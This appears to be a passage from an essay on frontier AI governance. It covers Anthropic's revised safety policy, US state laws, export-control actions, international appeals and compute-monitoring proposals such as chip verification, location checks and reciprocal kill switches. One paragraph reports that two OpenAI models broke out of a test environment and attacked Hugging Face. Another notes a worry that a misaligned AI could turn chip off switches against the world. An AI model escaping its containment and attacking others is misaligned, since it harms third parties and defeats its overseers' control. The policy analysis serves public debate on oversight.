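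Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic is now willing to reach a threshold first. Under the second version, it could relax its safeguards when a competitor had already reached the threshold or was about to, so that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. He expects the change to leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. That is a problem for Karnofsky's route, because companies that copied Anthropic's promise can also copy its retreat. Williams and Freund share the worry, but on balance prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

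Version 3.0 is less of a reversal for Karnofsky than for Anthropic. He wrote in *What AI companies can do today to help* that company commitments "should generally be non-binding", because it is hard to predict the future in enough detail. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued for releasing risk policies early and improving them later. His claim that the race is not a coordination problem goes back to the *Playbook*, where he blamed the race on people who do not believe in existential risk or do not care about it, rather than on game theory. He also warned in the 2022 post that cautious actors who gave up building AI would leave the most powerful systems to everyone else.

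The role Karnofsky gave promises in his 2022 route does not fit what happened later. He expected a company to find it hard to deploy a dangerous system after promising not to. Anthropic had perhaps the strongest such promise and a staff unusually sympathetic to it, yet it dropped the promise before it had to give anything up to keep it. Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs, and his 2023 writing supports this, since it said that RSPs would not be enough without regulation. But if a company won't keep a promise that requires a large sacrifice, the promise is mainly useful as preparation for a law that can bind the company even then.

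### State laws and federal orders

Lawmakers have copied the companies, much as Karnofsky hoped. Williams and Freund describe frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers, reports that the law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

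Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The requirement is the closest thing so far to the profession of auditors described in the *Playbook*.

These laws mostly help governments learn what companies are doing, and do much less to stop a dangerous project. Karnofsky wrote in February that nobody had come close to passing a law requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. He thinks politicians find it much easier to require what companies already do, and care enormously about not slowing the industry. If so, regulation built on company practice will tend to include only the measures that burden companies least.

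The federal government has shown it can stop a model but has not explained when it will. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary system in which the government could examine top models before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls this in effect a licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, apparently not even the administration. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

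A company cannot comply with a standard it has never seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are responding to danger or to politics. The orders also come too late in the process. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them was a research system that OpenAI never intended to release, so controls on public releases would not have covered it.

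Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the government be able to block internal training and use as well as releases, through a well-defined process. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

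Anthropic has taken two small steps of this kind on its own. It delayed a training run by six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and is trying out a 14-day waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He expects the proposed legal waiting period to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that even the proposed law would delay these milestones by months rather than years.

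### Appeals for international rules

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have also endorsed the statement as companies, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

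This is some evidence against Karnofsky's view of the race. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described the situation he says does not exist, in which the companies would be safer slowing down together but each would lose out by doing so alone. Yet signing a statement is easy, and this one does not call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. One capable developer that welcomes its competitors' restraint is also enough to spoil a voluntary deal. Karnofsky had conceded to 80,000 Hours that if all the leading companies had RSPs, and went ahead only because they feared one another, the problem should be solvable. The statement makes that look more plausible among American companies than it did in February.

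*Pacing the Frontier* lacks a mechanism. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. The campaign also lacks the support of China, which has called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even if every signatory kept its word, most of the world's frontier AI development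 would either fall outside the agreement or undergo outside testing only when the developer considered it appropriate.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal is the closest of the three to Karnofsky's treaties and includes the countries missing from the Paris Call. But it is a request that no government has to answer, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

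### Rules that slow only the careful

All of these measures face the objection that partial enforcement slows down only the careful companies. Version 3.0 is partly a response to this objection, since Karnofsky no longer wants a careful company to commit to slowing down alone. A law that binds all the large American companies weakens the objection because it slows them all down. But the RAISE Act does not cover a developer with little revenue, and no state law can do much about a laboratory in China. The force of the objection then depends on how long a developer outside the law's reach would need to become as dangerous as the leaders are today.

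Carl Shulman's comment in the *Playbook* implies a simple formula. Suppose that a defector has 1/k of the leaders' effective compute, and that its effective compute grows g-fold each year. After t years it has gᵗ/k times what the leaders had at the start. It reaches their starting point when gᵗ = k, which gives:

t = ln k / ln g

With k = 16 and g = 4, the defector needs two years. If progress is twice as fast, so that fourfold growth takes six months, then g = 16 and the defector needs one year.

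A monitor could extend the delay from two years to four by cutting the defector's starting share from 1/16 to 1/256, or by holding the defector's growth to twofold a year instead of fourfold. Limiting growth may be more practical if growth depends on buying large numbers of chips.

The calculation assumes that danger depends only on effective compute, that growth is steady, and that the defector's growth does not depend on anyone else's. The last assumption is doubtful. An outlawed project may struggle to buy chips and hire researchers, which would lengthen the delay. If it steals the leaders' weights, the delay may almost vanish. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and can steal American algorithms. Slowing the American leaders would therefore also slow some of their pursuers, which weakens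 the objection.

Whether a year or two is enough depends on what researchers can do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Rules that hold a defector back for two years would be very valuable on their own if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, they would mainly give governments time to negotiate an agreement that includes China.

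## Computing power as the thing to monitor

A rule that limits computing power can hold back a defector only if someone knows how much the defector has. Karnofsky wrote very little about this in 2022. He suggested that governments look for secretive projects using "huge amounts of compute", and put his other ideas in footnotes to a longer essay. The chips that matter most for AI could have features that let others monitor how the chips are used, or even shut them down. Parties could trade access to those features, somewhat in the spirit of the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. Large compute providers could also favour developers that the IAIA had endorsed.

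Many of these ideas predate Karnofsky's post. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) both credit Tim Hwang's work from 2018 with drawing attention to compute as a way to shape the effects of AI. The United States restricted exports of high-performance chips to China in October 2022, two months before the post. Nvidia had already used firmware (a chip's built-in software) to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, which set a commercial precedent for chips that restrict what their owners can do. Karnofsky's most distinctive suggestion seems to be the reciprocal bargain, in which rivals get access to each other's chips, but he gave it only one sentence. Other people worked out how any of these proposals might work in practice.

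### Why chips

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons to focus on computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, whereas anyone who has a dataset, algorithm or trained model can copy it. Computing power is also easy to measure. Finally, very few firms can make the chips. One company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

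But compute is only a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support a rule about safety itself. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. A monitor can therefore count chips to decide which projects to inspect, but the inspectors still have to find out what those projects are doing.

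### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. The number of chips it needs is:

N = 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the developer would spend about $1 billion on chips alone, and few buyers could spend that much unnoticed.

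Now suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. After two years, the same result would need 32,000 / 3² ≈ 3,600 chips, which would cost about $110 million. Many more organisations could afford that, and the chips would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues adopt, is a 2024 estimate of the historical trend and may be out of date. The trend was also uneven, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold on its own. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving twice as fast is another reason to consider a quicker pace. If efficiency gains sped up as much, the requirement would fall ninefold a year, and the developer would need only about 400 chips after two years.

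A fixed compute threshold therefore permits more capable systems every year. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with a permitted run about 15 months after its release.

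Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Shavit takes some comfort from this, because the runs that most concern society may be those at the frontier, which should remain easy to detect. That is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from the developers who first reach a given capability. But if that capability is dangerous whoever has it, the monitor must also watch the growing number of developers who reach it later.

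### Checking known data centres

A monitor has to check that declared data centres are doing what their owners say, and that nobody is running undeclared ones. Shavit's paper gives a detailed design for the first task. A chip that is training a model holds part of the model's weights in memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware would save a copy of those weights and record a hash, a short code that in practice identifies them uniquely. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate results. If an inspector picked that chip, the developer would have to show that the transcript produces the recorded weights. The inspector could then check whether the run followed the rules, ideally through a secure procedure that does not reveal the model or its data.

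Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If each randomly chosen chip has a probability q of holding evidence of a forbidden run, the number they must examine to catch the run with probability p is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Shavit imagines ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP lasting 30 days. About one chip in 8,300 would hold evidence of the run. A 90% chance of detection would require roughly 19,000 inspections a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The ageing problem could increase this number. If the run shrank to a third of its size each year and nothing else changed, monitoring would require about 2,100 inspectors after two years.

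Shavit's proposal goes much further than Karnofsky's remark that chips might report their use, but it leaves gaps. An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would also have to look for tampering. The same chips run climate models and other legitimate work, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell these jobs from AI training. Until someone finds one, owners would need a way to exempt some of their chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

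*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a newer approach that depends less on the chips. Devices attached to a data centre's network cables would record the traffic, and the owner would commit to a record of the work before knowing which parts an inspector will choose. Inspectors would then check random samples on isolated computers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that this level of detail matters because a model's total training compute, or the share of chips used for training, gives little information about whether a developer is complying with most of the rules governments might want.

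Nobody has yet shown that monitoring computing power works between hostile states. Still, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require governments to build and install special-purpose verification hardware.

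### Switching chips off

Sastry and colleagues also develop Karnofsky's idea of shutting chips down. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop if the licence expires. Large training runs could require digital signatures from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons take more than one person to unlock. Cloud companies could require audit results before renting out large amounts of compute, which would turn Karnofsky's suggestion about favouring endorsed developers into a rule.

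The 19 authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and they call this sort of enforcement highly speculative. They worry, among other things, that a misaligned AI might learn to use the off switches against the world's computers, which is a particular problem for a system meant to contain such AI.

The reciprocal bargain reappeared in July 2026 in Plan A, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and put nearly all their AI chips in data centres that both countries can audit. Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. They could also build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada,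 so that each could destroy the other's without bloodshed if the deal collapsed.

This is much harsher than Open Skies, but it addresses a real problem. Chips keep accumulating during a slowdown, so a race that resumed afterwards would be faster than the one the deal stopped. Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle to verification. Plan A puts the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. It gives this plan or something like it only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

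### Finding hidden chips

Karnofsky's sketch relied on states spying on AI projects without permission. The later proposals replace much of this spying with record-keeping and agreed inspections, and leave intelligence agencies to find whatever is missing from the records.

Shavit proposes tracking each new chip from the factory. But by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to locate some of them. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international chip registry, along with using satellites and classified sources to look for unreported data centres. They acknowledge that most large data centres contain general-purpose computers, so an image of a building may reveal little about whether it is used for AI, and that a determined state could build data centres underground at greater expense.

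Scher and colleagues would give the agencies the most to do. Their draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed in the worked example, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. To enforce the limit, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would combine evidence from sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would also track the people who could do the most dangerous research, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

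Plan A relies more on paperwork. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records could be used to find many of the others. The scenario assumes that each side hides the remaining 1.5%, and calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

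That margin may be less safe than it sounds. In a world with ten million chips like those in the worked example, 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for more than four simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Plan A's answer depends on the open projects staying far ahead of the secret one. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. They are right if one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe despite stronger competitors, while Plan A's reasoning applies better to a government seeking military superiority. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

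Hiding chips by scattering them is a less immediate worry. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even though it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could secretly use that many, but the number needed will fall as algorithms improve.

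### Algorithms, later gains and secrecy

Better algorithms are the most serious problem for all these schemes. If the threefold yearly trend continued, Scher and colleagues would have to lower their 16-chip limit to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to hold capability at the same level. They do not want governments to monitor home computers, so they propose to ban the research that produces better algorithms. The ban follows from their premises, but it is far more intrusive than counting chips. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so they would have to rely on interviews, informants and signs of unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs.

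Plan A instead requires companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, while its regulations steer them towards improvements that come from using more compute. Publication would help outsiders spot dangerous practices, but it would also give any secret project the latest methods. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, which announced the scenario, one critic argued that researchers would probably find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted legal restrictions on spreading such knowledge. A defender of the plan replied that these restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant thought that most algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, limits on compute would slow that progress too, and the treaty would last longer. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that an agreement between countries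 that distrust each other becomes impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, so the plan aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

Developers can also improve a model after its initial training, by fine-tuning it or giving it more computing time to work on each problem. A thief can copy a model's weights and run them on far fewer chips than it took to train them. Scher and colleagues respond that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because otherwise they would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. They say the same would apply to AI that can substantially automate its own development. AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, so training limits alone may soon not be enough. Network monitoring could help because it can cover the running of models as well as their training.

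Commercial secrecy is perhaps the easiest of these difficulties to reduce. Shavit would let security-conscious owners remove the storage from selected servers and send the chips to a neutral site, so inspectors would not have to enter the data centre. Under Plan A, customers' conversations stay private, but companies must give up their research secrets. Sastry and colleagues also worry that spies would target the regulator, which is a good reason for it to collect no more than the rules require.

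Even if governments could monitor computing power perfectly, they would still need a way to decide what to permit. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how the two countries would see each other's compute but lacks procedures for deciding what to do next. Such procedures matter because the decisions would depend on tests that have so far given ambiguous results.

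### Rules and location checks in late 2026

Existing laws use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, while the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither law requires chips to transmit data about their use.

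The American government has moved away from broad reporting requirements. A 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and the location of large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration also dropped a plan to cap chip exports to most countries. Controls on exports to China remain, but export controls restrict who can buy chips and do little to reveal how buyers use them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and favours tight controls, calls the controls on China very successful, but says that Chinese companies have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes.

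Location checks would make smuggling harder. A chip would respond to a signal from a trusted computer at a known location, using a secret key to prove its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, a response that arrives within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. A slow response shows much less, since the network may have caused the delay. Owners would have to let the signals through their firewalls, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

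In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. That December, Nvidia announced optional software that can help customers locate their chips. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed chip tracking as a measure for policy advocates to pursue. The think tank IFP recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to test the technology, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation. The second recommendation is close to what Karnofsky had in mind in 2022.
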